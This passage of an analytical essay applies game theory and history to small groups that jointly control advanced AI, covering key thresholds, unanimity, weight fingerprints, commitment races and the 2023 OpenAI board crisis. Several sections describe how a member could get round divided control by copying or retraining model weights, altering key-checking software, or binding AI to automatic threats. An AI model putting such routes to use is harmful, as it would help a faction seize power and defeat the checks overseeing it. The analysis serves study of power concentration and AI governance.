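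Suppose each of three members gets an equal key, and any two keys can issue an order. B and C can order the machines to arrest A and cancel A's key. An order still needs two keys, so neither B nor C can then remove the other, and neither has to fear being next. Any other pair could do the same to the third member. Equal keys therefore remove the protection the group had with weights of 3, 4 and 5 and a simple majority, where the weaker partner in any plot had to fear the stronger one.

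Raising the threshold for expulsion can make a stable group unstable. When the keys of A, B and C carry the old weights of 3, 4 and 5, the trio is stable if a faction needs only half of the weight to expel someone, but it loses A if a faction needs more than two thirds. Two thirds of the total of 12 is 8. A and B have 7, and A and C have exactly 8, so neither pair can act, but B and C have 9 and can expel A. After that, neither can expel the other, because doing so would take more than 6 of the remaining 9, and B has 4 and C has 5.

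At a three-quarters threshold, a faction needs more than 9. B and C have exactly 9, so no pair can expel anyone and the trio is stable again.

The threshold determines whether anyone is expelled and, if so, who. The table applies the rule that the lightest stable coalition able to expel the other members prevails.

| Share a faction must exceed | Weight it must exceed | Who remains |
|---|---|---|
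| 50 per cent | 6 | A, B and C |
| 58 per cent | 6.96 | A and B |
| 60 per cent | 7.2 | B and C |
| 65 per cent | 7.8 | A and C |
| Two thirds | 8 | B and C |
| 75 per cent | 9 | A, B and C |

At a threshold of 58 per cent, A and B have just enough weight to expel C, the strongest member. B could not then expel A, because that would take more than 4.06 of their combined 7 and B has only 4. At 60 per cent, A and B are too weak to expel C, and A cannot safely join C to expel B, because C's 5 would then be more than 60 per cent of their combined 8. At 65 per cent, C would need more than 5.2 to expel A, so A and C can safely expel B.

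This happens because raising the threshold makes every expulsion harder, including the second one, which B would otherwise have to fear. With a threshold between about 56 and 75 per cent, B and C together are strong enough to expel A but too evenly matched for one to then expel the other, so they can get rid of A safely.

A member's safety also depends on whether the number of keys required falls when the group shrinks. Suppose four equal members need three keys to act, and three of them expel the fourth. If the machines now accept two keys out of three, each remaining member has a one in three risk of being expelled next, which might deter a cautious member from joining the expulsion. If the machines still require three keys, each remaining member has a veto and is safe. The fourth member is therefore in more danger when the requirement stays at three, because the others can expel him without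 putting themselves at risk.

A member is certain to be safe from the others only if the threshold is at least 100 per cent minus that member's own share. A has a quarter of the weight, so a threshold of 75 per cent protects A with no margin. If C's weight rose from 5 to 5.1, B and C would together have 9.1 out of 12.1, slightly more than three quarters, and could expel A. If A's weight fell to 1, A would need a threshold of 90 per cent. Keys with fixed weights avoid this problem as long as control depends on the keys.

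### Unanimity and deadlock

If every order to the AI needs the keys of all three members, no faction can turn it against anyone. This is the only rule that protects each member regardless of their voting weights, but it also lets any member block every order.

Some stoppages will be accidental. Suppose each key is unavailable on 5 per cent of days because its holder is ill, travelling or has lost it, and that these absences are unrelated. A group that needs any two of the three keys can act on 99.3 per cent of days, while one that needs all three can act on only 85.7 per cent and is stopped for about 52 days a year. If A dies and nobody has a spare key, a group that needs all three can never act again.

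Other stoppages will be deliberate. A could refuse to approve the defence of a data centre until B and C gave up a larger share of the AI's output. The more urgent the order, the more A could demand. B and C might then look for a way to act without A, which the rule was meant to prevent. They might also send bodyguards to force A to use the key, so A would need protection that did not depend on the machines.

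A group could reduce these drawbacks by using different rules for different orders. Forethought similarly suggests that larger changes of objective should need more approvals. One member's approval might be enough to continue an existing defence and two members' for ordinary business, but using force against a member or making any change to the keys would need all three. B and C could then describe A's arrest as ordinary security work, however, and somebody would have to decide whether it was.

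The group could appoint a committee to interpret the rules and train the machines to follow its rulings. Forethought warns that such a committee could itself stage a coup. An army would probably ignore a supreme court that suddenly claimed the powers of the government and the legislature, but machines trained to defer completely to a committee would obey a similar claim. Forethought suggests training AI to predict what the committee would say if its members were acting in good faith. This seems safer, but the group would again be relying on the AI's judgment, and divided control was attractive because it avoided that.

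An off-switch needs less judgment. Forethought proposes giving autonomous weapons an off-switch that humans control remotely and that runs on simple fixed code instead of a neural network. If each member had such a switch, A could stop an attack even after B and C had gained control of the weapons' orders. But C could also switch off everyone's weapons and attack with private guards, so the switches would protect A only if the members' remaining forces were fairly evenly matched.

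The group must also decide what the machines do when the members can't agree. If the machines keep following their last approved orders, deadlock favours whoever likes those orders. For example, C might win temporary control of all the data centres during an emergency and then refuse to approve ending that control. Putting an expiry date on every important order would avoid this, but it would also create more occasions for deadlock.

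### Who can change the rule or copy the model

Even if only a unanimous vote can amend the rule, whoever maintains the software that implements it may be able to change it without a vote. If C's engineers write the program that checks the keys, an ordinary update could make it accept C's key alone. A and B would need their own engineers to review each update, and would have to understand enough to know when to refuse one.

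Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model immediately after training. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and altering the weights would almost certainly change it. If A, B and C each keep a copy of the fingerprint, they can check regularly that nobody has tampered with the model. The check cannot reveal a secret loyalty that was already there when training ended, and such a loyalty would defeat divided control from the start.

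A fingerprint also does not prevent copying. C could copy the weights and run the copy on a system that does not require keys, while the untouched original would still pass every check. If the model refused to help C against the others, C could retrain the copy. Forethought notes that any further training could produce a model that breaks its original rules, and that technical staff retrain models all the time in ordinary research. A ban on retraining would therefore stop a good deal of useful work.

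Chips are easier to divide than models, because nobody can duplicate a data centre overnight. A copied model is of limited use without one. If A, B and C each guarded a third of the chips, C could run a stolen copy only on its own third, while A and B would have twice as much computing power to use against it. This would protect them from C alone, but B and C together would still have two thirds of the chips to use against A.

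The members would also have to know where all the chips were. Outside auditors could count the chips and check what was running on them, as long as the auditors were independent enough to report C to A and B. Such auditors could also report all three members to the public.

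## Does AI shift power too fast for mutual fear to work?

Keys, councils and mutual fear all work better when members expect the balance of power to stay about the same from year to year. AI could upset that balance, because the member who controls the best model may grow stronger every month while the others don't. Members who expect to fall behind then have a reason to act before that happens.

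### How large a shift has to be

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out a general test for when such a change leads to a fight. Start with everything the two sides have to divide, now and in the future, and subtract what each could secure by fighting today. The remainder is the bargaining surplus, which the two sides save by keeping the peace. They fight if the amount the rising side could secure by force grows by more than this surplus in a single period. In symbols, war follows when

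δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)],

where M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining sides could secure by fighting, B is the value of the whole prize and δ is the discount factor.

As in Fearon's example, the rising side can offer at most all of this period's benefit plus whatever later share the others believe it will hand over. The later share it can credibly promise shrinks as the rising side's future strength grows.

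In Fearon's model, war causes a one-off loss, so patient rivals fight over even a small lasting shift in power. Powell assumes instead that fighting permanently destroys a fraction d of the benefits. Patient rivals then fight only if the rising side's chance of winning increases by more than d/(1 − d). If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points, but if it would destroy a twentieth, a little over 5 points is enough. A ruling group may be closer to the second case, because cancelling a colleague's password does much less damage than a war between states. AI could therefore make expulsions more likely by making them less destructive, even if it shifted power slowly.

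Powell found the same mechanism behind surprise attacks. Suppose two sides are equally strong, but each wins 60 per cent of the time if it strikes first and 40 per cent if the other does. A side that waits gives the other the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden 20-point shift in power. Patient rivals will then fight if fighting would destroy less than a sixth of the benefits.

Concessions can shift power too. In a later model by Fearon, two countries can make many small territorial adjustments without ever fighting, even though each one leaves the loser slightly weaker. Powell pointed out that this may fail when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts a lot of power at once. In a ruling group, the equivalent is any concession that takes one member past the threshold.

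### A member about to outgrow the others

Suppose A still has a weight of 3 and B has 4, while C's weight, x, is growing. The trio is stable while x is between 4 and 7, because the weaker partner in any plot would be overthrown next. Even if x grows smoothly, C becomes able to rule alone as soon as x passes 7, because it then outweighs A and B together.

Suppose C's weight, x, is 5 now and everyone expects it to be 8 next period. If A waits, A gets 3/12 of the prize this period and nothing after that. If A helps B expel C now, A gets 3/7 this period and then nothing, because B will remove A. A therefore does better by joining B. B also wants to expel C, since B gets 4/7 now and the whole prize later. The group therefore breaks up before C's weight rises. A's patience normally keeps A out of such plots, but it makes no difference here because A has no future in the group to protect.

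C could try to buy A off by giving up its own share for this period, which would raise A's share from 3/12 to 8/12. But B can offer A the entire prize this period, since B will have everything afterwards. To match that, C would have to promise A something from next period, and A would have no reason to believe that promise.

C might do better by giving A power instead of money. If C transfers 0.8 of its weight to A now, A, B and C will have weights of 3.8, 4 and 4.2. After C gains the expected 3, it will have 7.2, less than A and B's combined 7.8, so the trio is stable before and after the shift. This works only if C can give the weight away without keeping a copy of whatever it came from, and if the forecast is right. If C gains 4 instead of 3, it will have 8.2 and rule alone.

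A promise from C to give A a small share of the prize would also work, if A could believe it. With a discount factor of 0.9, A would rather wait than join B if A were certain to get just 2 per cent of the prize from C in every later period. C could easily give up that much, but after passing 7 it could also stop whenever it liked.

Members will rarely know exactly when one of them will pass the threshold. Suppose C has a fixed chance of passing it each year, after which A gets nothing. Whether A joins B then depends on how long their partnership would last before B removed A. The table again uses a discount factor of 0.9 a year.

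| Years before B would remove A | Yearly chance of C passing 7 above which A joins B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54 per cent |
| 2 | 23 per cent |
| 3 | 13 per cent |
| 5 | 5 per cent |

A therefore doesn't need to be sure that C is about to take over. If A expects three good years with B, a one-in-seven chance of a takeover each year is enough.

This illustration rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that weights add up, that everyone knows the forecast, and that C cannot strike first or hide its growth. C would want to hide it, because A has no reason to join a plot against growth it doesn't expect. The example also assumes that A and B can remove C without damaging the prize. If removing C destroyed more than 5/12 of the prize, or about 42 per cent, A would do better to wait, even knowing that C would take over next period. A group is therefore much safer from this kind of plot if it cannot run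 its AI without C.

Slower growth would not remove every reason to fight. Powell describes how the cost of being permanently on guard can also lead to war, even if the balance of power never changes. Suppose two equal members each receive 50 a year and spend 15 of it on guards and audits to deter the other, leaving each with 35. If a fight would destroy a fifth of the total, the winner would keep 80 a year and no longer need to guard against anyone. An even chance of winning is then worth 40 a year, so both would rather fight. The safeguards that make divided control work could create this problem if they were expensive enough.

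A faction may also start a fight with outsiders to protect itself at home. In another of Powell's models, a state goes to war because victory would help the ruling faction stay in power, even though the state would do better to settle. This is more likely when the state would probably win, its losses would be small, and holding power is worth a lot. A group whose AI was far ahead of everyone else's would meet the first two conditions, so a member who was losing power within the group might welcome a foreign crisis.

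### Stalin's colleagues

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's main historical example is the Politburo, the committee that led the Soviet Communist Party. Of the 40 people who became members between 1919 and 1952, 28 died in those years, 17 of them executed by decision of the Politburo itself. The survivors still served together for decades.

In their reading, Stalin's death in March 1953 was a sudden shift in power of the kind that breaks up a stable group. Without Stalin's 20, the stable group of five becomes the group with weights of 3, 4, 5 and 10, whose three weaker members expel the strongest. Lavrentii Beria, who controlled the police and the security services, fits the role of the member with 10. His colleagues arrested him in June 1953 and had him shot that December. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, repeat this interpretation but call it a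 stylized example.

Acemoglu and his co-authors fitted the model to these events afterwards, giving Beria a power of 10 that nobody had measured. If Beria had won, a historian could have given him 13 and used the same theory to explain why he ruled alone. His colleagues may not have known how powerful each of them was either. In October 1952 Stalin had replaced the Politburo with a Presidium of 25 people, and other leaders did not know how he had chosen them.

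What happened next is a slightly better test of the theory, which implies that the three who remained should have been stable. Instead, Nikita Khrushchev gradually rose above the others. Most of the leadership tried to remove him in 1957, but he appealed to the larger Central Committee and won, and his opponents lost their posts. His colleagues deposed him in 1964. None of these losers was executed, so losing had become much less dangerous, which would have made plotting less frightening. But the three-member group is a simplification of a larger leadership, so its failure to last doesn't refute the theory.

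Beria's fall also depended on people whom an AI might replace. Because he commanded the security forces, his colleagues needed army officers to arrest him. If a single AI had run both the army and the police and obeyed Beria, his colleagues would have had nobody to ask.

### How often insiders remove a ruler

Egorov and Sonin cite Milan Svolik's count of 205 coups against 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. The 303 include only rulers who lost power by unconstitutional means. Popular uprisings removed 32 of the others, public pressure for democracy 30, assassins 20 and foreign powers 16. Insiders therefore removed about two thirds of the rulers who were forced out, but this doesn't mean they removed two thirds of all dictators.

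Svolik later examined all changes of leader in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008. Gehlbach and colleagues report that about two thirds of these changes broke official rules or established conventions, almost half involved the military, and about a third involved overt violence. If coups made up two thirds of the irregular changes, as in the earlier count, they would account for a little under half of all changes. This is a rough guess, because the two counts cover different years and may define irregular changes differently.

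These figures track leaders, but the disagreement between Tullock and the theory of mutual fear is about groups. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright come closer to the question in *The New Dictators* (2016) by looking at how regimes are organised. They found that regimes dominated by one person rose from 23 per cent of all dictatorships in 1988 to 40 per cent by the time they wrote. But many party dictatorships collapsed after the Cold War, which would have raised that share even if no surviving group had come under one person's control.

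Svolik's 2009 theory, which Gehlbach and colleagues summarise, also models how the change might happen. In it, supporters cannot see everything the dictator does, so he can take power from them little by little until he no longer needs them. This is worrying for A and B. They might unite against C after a dramatic forecast, but a series of ordinary software updates might take C past 7 before they agreed that anything was wrong.

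### Five days at OpenAI

The closest modern case of a struggle within a small group controlling an advanced AI took place at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in November 2023. A nonprofit's board formally controlled the business. The board had six directors, each with one vote. Three of them worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, came from outside the company. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied the computing power, had no vote, and neither did the other investors.

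On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed him and Brockman from the board. The company's announcement said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The outcome matches, by coincidence, what the theory of mutual fear predicts for six members with exactly equal votes. Four can outvote the other two, and a group of four equals is then stable.

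Later accounts suggest that timing and secrecy mattered a lot. In a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said that for at least a year he had considered removing Altman, and that he had been waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, which changed the majority, and new appointments could have changed it back. Toner said in a 2024 interview on *The TED AI Show* that the directors told almost nobody beforehand because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them.

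The four directors who voted to dismiss Altman lost control of the company within five days. Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned, and the letter said Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Many employees also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal was very unlikely to survive their departure. Sutskever signed the letter and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned as chief executive, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept a seat. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of an outside law firm's review, which found that the board had acted within its discretion but had not expected to destabilise the company.

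The directors had the votes to remove Altman, but the staff and Microsoft held most of the power. The staff could leave with the knowledge needed to build the next model, and Microsoft could hire them. In the example of A, B and C, A is better off leaving C in place if removing C would destroy more than 42 per cent of the prize. Removing Altman threatened to destroy a far larger share.

If AI had been doing the employees' work, their letter would have been much less of a threat. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, distinguishes two kinds of leverage over an AI: it may depend on what people supply, or they may be able to do it serious harm. Mohseni adds that if the AI is only a tool, the leverage is over the people who control it, so the distinction also applies to a company's staff and its leaders. AIs that did the employees' research would take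 away the first kind of leverage. Employees could still leak secrets or testify in court, but they couldn't stop the work by leaving.

It is less obvious who would have benefited. The board's decision would probably have stood if the board had held the credentials for the AI, but Altman might have ignored the vote if he had held them. Microsoft would have kept its influence in either case, because an AI workforce needs data centres even more than a human one does. Automation would have made the outcome depend on who controlled the credentials and the chips, and much less on what 770 employees wanted.

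This is a single, mild case. The directors worked under ordinary law, nobody risked prison or death, and the people they removed could come back. The case is good evidence that formal votes can be a poor measure of power, but we can learn little from it about whether people who could lose everything would be more careful or more ruthless.

### Allies who must later divide the prize

Laboratory experiments show more directly how people treat an ally after defeating a common enemy. In *Brothers in Arms* (2013), Changxia Ke, Kai Konrad and Florian Morath had two allied players compete against a third for a cash prize. Allies who won split the prize equally in some versions and had to compete with each other for it in others.

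Standard theory predicts that an alliance will be weaker from the start if its members must fight each other for the prize after winning. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of everything the players spend on fighting. If the allies will share the prize, victory is worth half the prize to each of them. If they will fight over it, victory is worth only a quarter, because each has a 50% chance of winning the second fight and will spend a quarter of the prize's value on it. Their opponent is a lone player who would keep the whole prize. In equilibrium, the alliance beats this player a third of the time if the allies will share, but only a fifth of the time if they will fight each other.

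In practice, the prospect of fighting each other later did not discourage the allies from trying hard to beat the outsider. But their solidarity could fade quickly once they had won.

In a second experiment, *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (2015), the same researchers let victorious allies choose between sharing the prize and fighting over it. They fought more often when sharing would have divided the prize unequally. Allies could also declare in advance that they would not attack each other, but because nothing enforced these declarations, they did not make peace more likely.

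Both results are evidence against relying on goodwill within a ruling group once its common enemy is gone. The experiments are a weaker test of mutual fear, because a winning alliance has only two members and neither has to worry about a third. They also used modest sums of money, and no player grew visibly stronger during them. A closer test would start with three players, let one gain strength at a known rate, and record whether the other two acted against that player before it passed the threshold.

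### How fast AI is improving now

The best recent evidence on speed comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks at the task, studying internal data on models, computing power and staff from Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

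The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

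Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that for AI to double the overall pace of progress, it must speed up individual researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Better models come partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by roughly the square of the speedup in methods, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises the guess to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelve times.

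Neither figure measures a shift of power within a group. If A, B and C all use the same AI in the same way, a better model may strengthen them equally. The balance of power shifts only if one member gains more than the others. For instance, C's engineers might work ten times as fast with a model that A's officers aren't allowed to use. Cotra's estimate is therefore a better guide than METR's to what exclusive access could do, but it is also less certain.

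A faster pace matters even if C's advantage is small, because it leaves the others less time. Suppose C's weight starts at 5 and doubles every two years, while A and B stay at 3 and 4. C will pass their combined weight of 7 after about a year. If the pace doubles, C will pass it in about six months. A council that meets every three months would then have two meetings instead of four to notice the problem and agree on a remedy. In Powell's terms, the shift per period has roughly doubled, unless the members also meet and renegotiate twice as often.

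History is little help in judging what people do in that position. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, which suggests that declining powers often strike first. But *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that large and rapid economic shifts between states are very rare, and the declines Taylor had in mind took years or decades. The Politburo's sudden shift came from a death, and OpenAI's from three resignations. None of these cases involved one member whose technology was quickly making the others unnecessary, so they can't show whether the others would strike early, bargain for a share of the new power, or fail to notice.

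The last possibility deserves more attention than it gets in the models, where everyone knows the forecast. Even with access to internal data, METR needed 11 weeks to produce an estimate that ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. If C were six months from passing 7, a similar study would take A and B almost half of that time, and C could decide which parts of the evidence they saw.

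## Does the power to commit protect the whole group or a faction?

Binding promises might hold the group together when power shifts too fast for fear to do so. But a promise binds only the people who make it, and two members can make one without the third. Fear keeps A, B and C (with weights of 3, 4 and 5) together partly because none of them can make a binding promise to another. A device that let them make such promises could break up a group that would otherwise have lasted.

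### One reliable promise

Suppose the only change is that B can now make unbreakable promises, and B promises never to expel A. Until now A has refused to join B against C, because B would have turned on A next. With that danger gone, A accepts, and the two use their combined strength of 7 to expel C. A's share of the prize rises from 25 to 43 per cent and B's from 33 to 57 per cent, while C, the strongest member, gets nothing.

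The outcome depends on who has the device. If only A has it, nothing changes, because A is the weaker partner in every pair and nobody was afraid of A before. If only C has it, C can choose a partner and will choose A, because C keeps five eighths of the prize with A but only five ninths with B. If all three have it, A and B choose each other, because each gets a larger share that way than with C.

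| Who can make binding promises | Who remains | Their shares |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or only A | A, B and C | 25, 33 and 42 per cent |
| Only B | A and B | 43 and 57 per cent |
| Only C | A and C | 37.5 and 62.5 per cent |
| All three | A and B | 43 and 57 per cent |

C therefore has a reason to want either a monopoly on such devices or a ban on them.

B could have made a broader promise never to help expel anyone. The trio would then stay together, because B would refuse every plot and A would still be too afraid of C to join one. But B gets only 33 per cent with the broader promise, compared with 57 per cent with the narrower one.

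### When the losers keep their votes

Something similar happens in democracies. In *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?*, Acemoglu and colleagues compare their purge game with a democratic version, in which members who lose power keep their votes. If A has 3 votes, B has 4 and C has 5, A and B can form a government with 7 of the 12. B cannot then drop A and govern alone, because B's 4 votes are not a majority and the others can still vote. A can therefore join safely without any promise from B, and the smallest winning coalition takes office.

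In both cases, making A secure leads to C being excluded. In the democracy, C goes into opposition with 5 votes and can return to government when A and B fall out, but in the ruling group C loses everything. A member in C's position may be worst off when promises are reliable but the losers have no protection.

### No division is safe from every pair

So far the survivors have split the prize in proportion to their weights. But members who can bind themselves can also promise one another larger shares. Suppose A and B have agreed to expel C and take half each. C can offer A 60 per cent, keep 40, and promise never to expel A. B, now facing expulsion, can offer C an even split. A can then offer B 60 per cent, and so on. Both partners gain from each new deal, and the bidding may never end.

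Game theorists say that this game has an empty core. The core is the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by acting alone. A division is in the core only if each of the three pairs already holds the whole prize, since otherwise that pair could do better by seizing it. The pairs' holdings would then add up to three times the prize. But each member belongs to two pairs, so the holdings always add up to twice the prize. *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core* calls such games inherently unstable, because some subset of the players always wants to break away.

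An exception arises when a member is indispensable. *Links Are Not Enough* (2026), which studies how countries bargain over joint agreements, applies the classical result that stable divisions (the core) then exist and give the whole surplus to the indispensable parties. If no pair could govern without B's signature, the only stable division would give B everything. If the machines needed all three keys, all three members would be indispensable and no pair could overturn any division. This is another argument for requiring unanimity, despite the deadlocks it causes.

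Losses from an expulsion would also help, but only if they were very large. *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* (2015) gives an example in which any pair can obtain only three quarters of what all three members produce together, and the core is still empty, meaning that under every division some pair could gain by expelling the third member. If the total is 1, the three pairs could obtain 0.75 each, or 2.25 altogether. Any division of the total gives the three pairs only 2 altogether, because each member's share is counted in two pairs. An equal division becomes safe once a pair can obtain no more than two thirds of the total, so removing a member would have to destroy at least a third of it.

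C's greater weight no longer gives it an advantage in this bidding. Any two members can win, so A, B and C have equal bargaining power, and the outcome depends on which two sign an irrevocable pact first. The pact ends the bidding on the terms those two have reached by then, and the third member gets nothing.

### Racing to sign first

Suppose each pair is equally likely to sign first and then splits the prize equally. Each member has a two in three chance of getting half and otherwise gets nothing. That averages a third, but with the square-root values used earlier for risk-averse members, it is worth only as much as a guaranteed 22 per cent. Even A, who gets only 25 per cent when fear keeps the peace, would be worse off. All three would prefer that nobody had invented the device, but once it exists, each has a reason to use it before the others do.

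*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a general form of this trap, which affects agents who choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such agents make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. In a game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If two such drivers play, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other will then swerve to avoid a crash.

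Each agent would do better if everyone took time to learn and think before committing. But an agent that waits may find that another has already committed, so they all commit too early, when they know least. Two agents may also commit without knowing that the other is doing the same, like two drivers playing chicken who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying but define it slightly differently. They meet years later and end up in all-out war.

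A ruling group could make the same mistake over two reasonable ideas of fairness. Suppose A binds an AI to fight anyone who leaves A with less than an equal share of the prize, and C binds another to fight anyone who leaves C with less than its weight deserves. A demands 33 per cent, C demands 42, and B expects 33 by either standard, which adds up to 108 per cent. A and C would then go to war over the extra 8 per cent, because neither could back down.

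*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025 (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), tried to solve this problem. It originally argued that an agent could easily resist the influence of others by not simulating them until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The proposed scheme might still stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating to disaster, which would help A and C.

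Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races are a big problem, and some features of a ruling group make them less likely. Its members know one another and can ask what a colleague has signed. People also find it hard to bind themselves on a whim, while an AI may need only a change to its code. The members could therefore race only as fast as they were willing to hand decisions over to AI. But a pact against a third member has to be secret, and secrecy allows incompatible commitments to accumulate.

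### Threats that use the same device

C can gain from a binding commitment without expelling anyone. Suppose C threatens to wreck the data centres unless A and B each hand over half of their shares. An ordinary threat wouldn't be believable, because C would lose its own 42 per cent by carrying it out. But if C binds an AI to wreck the data centres automatically if they refuse, A and B do better to comply. C ends up with 71 per cent, A with 12.5 and B with about 17. All three are still members, so the group would look stable from outside.

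Hammond and colleagues warn of this kind of extortion. Their examples include ransomware, which works better when the hacker can guarantee to restore the victim's data after payment, and AI-controlled weapons tied to complicated demands. They also warn that removing human control makes mistakes harder to stop. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

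They suggest limiting the kinds of commitment AI may carry out and keeping people able to intervene in the most dangerous ones. But they acknowledge that a commitment may be believable only to the extent that nobody can intervene. A ruling group would also have difficulty deciding what to prohibit. A rule against threats would stop C's extortion, but it would allow B's promise to A, which contains no threat and still gets C expelled.

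### An agreement that comes first

All three members could try to prevent this by signing an agreement before any two of them do. It would prohibit any pact that excludes a member, and the AI enforcing it would treat an attempt to make one as an attack on that member. B could still promise never to expel A, but the promise would no longer help them get rid of C, because the AI would defend C.

Members who fear losing have good reason to sign. With the square-root values, all three prefer their present shares to the race. If they didn't mind risk, A would be the one reluctant to sign. A would average 33 per cent from the race, compared with 25 under the present balance, so A would demand a third in return for signing. The extra share would have to come from C, since B has a third already, but C would still avoid a one in three chance of losing everything.

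It would also be safer to sign the prohibition before negotiating shares. While the members argue over shares, any two of them can sign a pact of their own, and because the core is empty, some pair will always have a reason to. A waiting period, in which no pact takes effect until every member has seen it for a month, would be a weaker substitute, because it would give an excluded member time to make a better offer but that would only start the bidding again.

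An agreement of this kind covers only the commitment devices that the enforcing AI can detect. A and B could exchange evidence of each other's crimes, much as Schelling's prisoner might with the kidnapper, without any software recording it. They might also have signed an irrevocable pact before the group made its agreement. The agreement could not cancel that pact, so the AI would have to be strong enough to defend C against two members who could not stop even if they wanted to.

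### When a full agreement lasts

A mathematical result seems to support the all-member agreement. In *Does the grand coalition form?*, Heitzig (2026) models players who can repeatedly sign and cancel binding agreements, such as countries linking their carbon markets, the paper's running example. An agreement needs the consent of everyone it covers. If a smaller agreement lapses, so does any larger one built on it. Depending on the rules, cancelling an agreement requires the consent of either just one of its members or everyone bound by the largest agreement that would lapse as a result.

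Heitzig proves that once the players reach an agreement covering everyone, they never cancel it, under either consent rule and however patient they are. If cancelling requires everyone's consent, every player would have to expect to gain from it. But the full agreement already produces the highest possible total, so at least one of them must lose.

When one player can cancel alone, the argument depends on timing. Suppose A and B signed a pact first and C joined them later. Cancelling the pact with A would also end the agreement with C. If B wanted that, B could have cancelled before C joined, with the same result, and would not have signed with C. Cancelling only the larger agreement would return B to having just the pact with A, the situation B had just chosen to leave.

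This is hard to apply to a ruling group because the model assumes that full cooperation always produces the largest total. In one of Heitzig's examples, three identical players produce 7.5 with no agreement, 10.5 when two of them cooperate, and 13.5 when all three do. But in the purge game, the prize is the same size however many people share it. A ruling group might come closer to Heitzig's case if its members could stop spending so much on guards against one another.

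Outsiders also fare much worse in a ruling group than in Heitzig's three-player game. When two of the players cooperate, each gets 3 and the third gets 4.5, because the outsider benefits without contributing. If the outsider joins later, the payoff rises to 5.5. Someone shut out of a ruling group is in prison or dead, and can't join a later agreement.

If Heitzig's rules allowed one player to cancel an agreement alone, A or B could end the full agreement and fall back on an earlier pact that left C out. But C would lose only the benefits of the full agreement, and any new agreement covering everybody would still need C's consent. The model has no move that permanently strips a player of power, and it doesn't cover the case in which one player withdraws from an agreement and the rest stay coordinated. It assumes that players can compensate one another with transfers of any size, which is plausible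 for money but less so for command of an army. It also assumes that agreements are enforced. Heitzig calls this the weakest point of treating a coalition as a single player, because a member who can't leave an agreement can still fail to honour it.

The result is therefore useful mainly for a group that has already removed its members' power to expel one another. It suggests that an agreement covering everybody in such a group needs no further protection against members changing their minds. It does not show how a group could remove the power to expel.

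Even in Heitzig's model, the players are sure to reach a full agreement only under certain conditions. They will if they are very impatient, or if there are only three of them and a technical condition rules out ties. With more players, a full agreement is also certain if each player prefers every possible full agreement to every partial arrangement and, where one player can cancel alone, no full agreement would be cancelled. Otherwise the players might keep signing and cancelling partial agreements for ever, though nobody knows whether that can really happen. An earlier four-player example of this failed when Heitzig adopted a stricter definition of a rational move.

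The problem is harder when players are patient, because they lose little by holding out for a better division. Negotiating through AI has the same effect by shortening the time between offers. The proof of the guarantee for three players doesn't cover A, B and C, because it assumes that a pair can only bring in the third player or dissolve. After expelling C, A and B could do neither to C's advantage.

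### A group that is itself a faction

An agreement among A, B and C leaves out the rest of society, to whom the whole ruling group is a faction. Heitzig warns that a full agreement among negotiating AI systems could be efficient for the people they represent but a cartel to everyone else, and that nothing in the model distinguishes the two. Similarly, Egorov and Sonin (2024) argue in *Authoritarian Institutions* that the institutions of existing dictatorships may help the economy at some stages of development and hold it back at others, but that their primary role is to keep the elite unaccountable.

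Better commitment devices could also make such a group more likely to take power. If AI replaces the people whose help coup leaders have needed, as Davidson suggested on AXRP, the plotters would depend mostly on one another, and their mutual distrust would be one of the few obstacles left.

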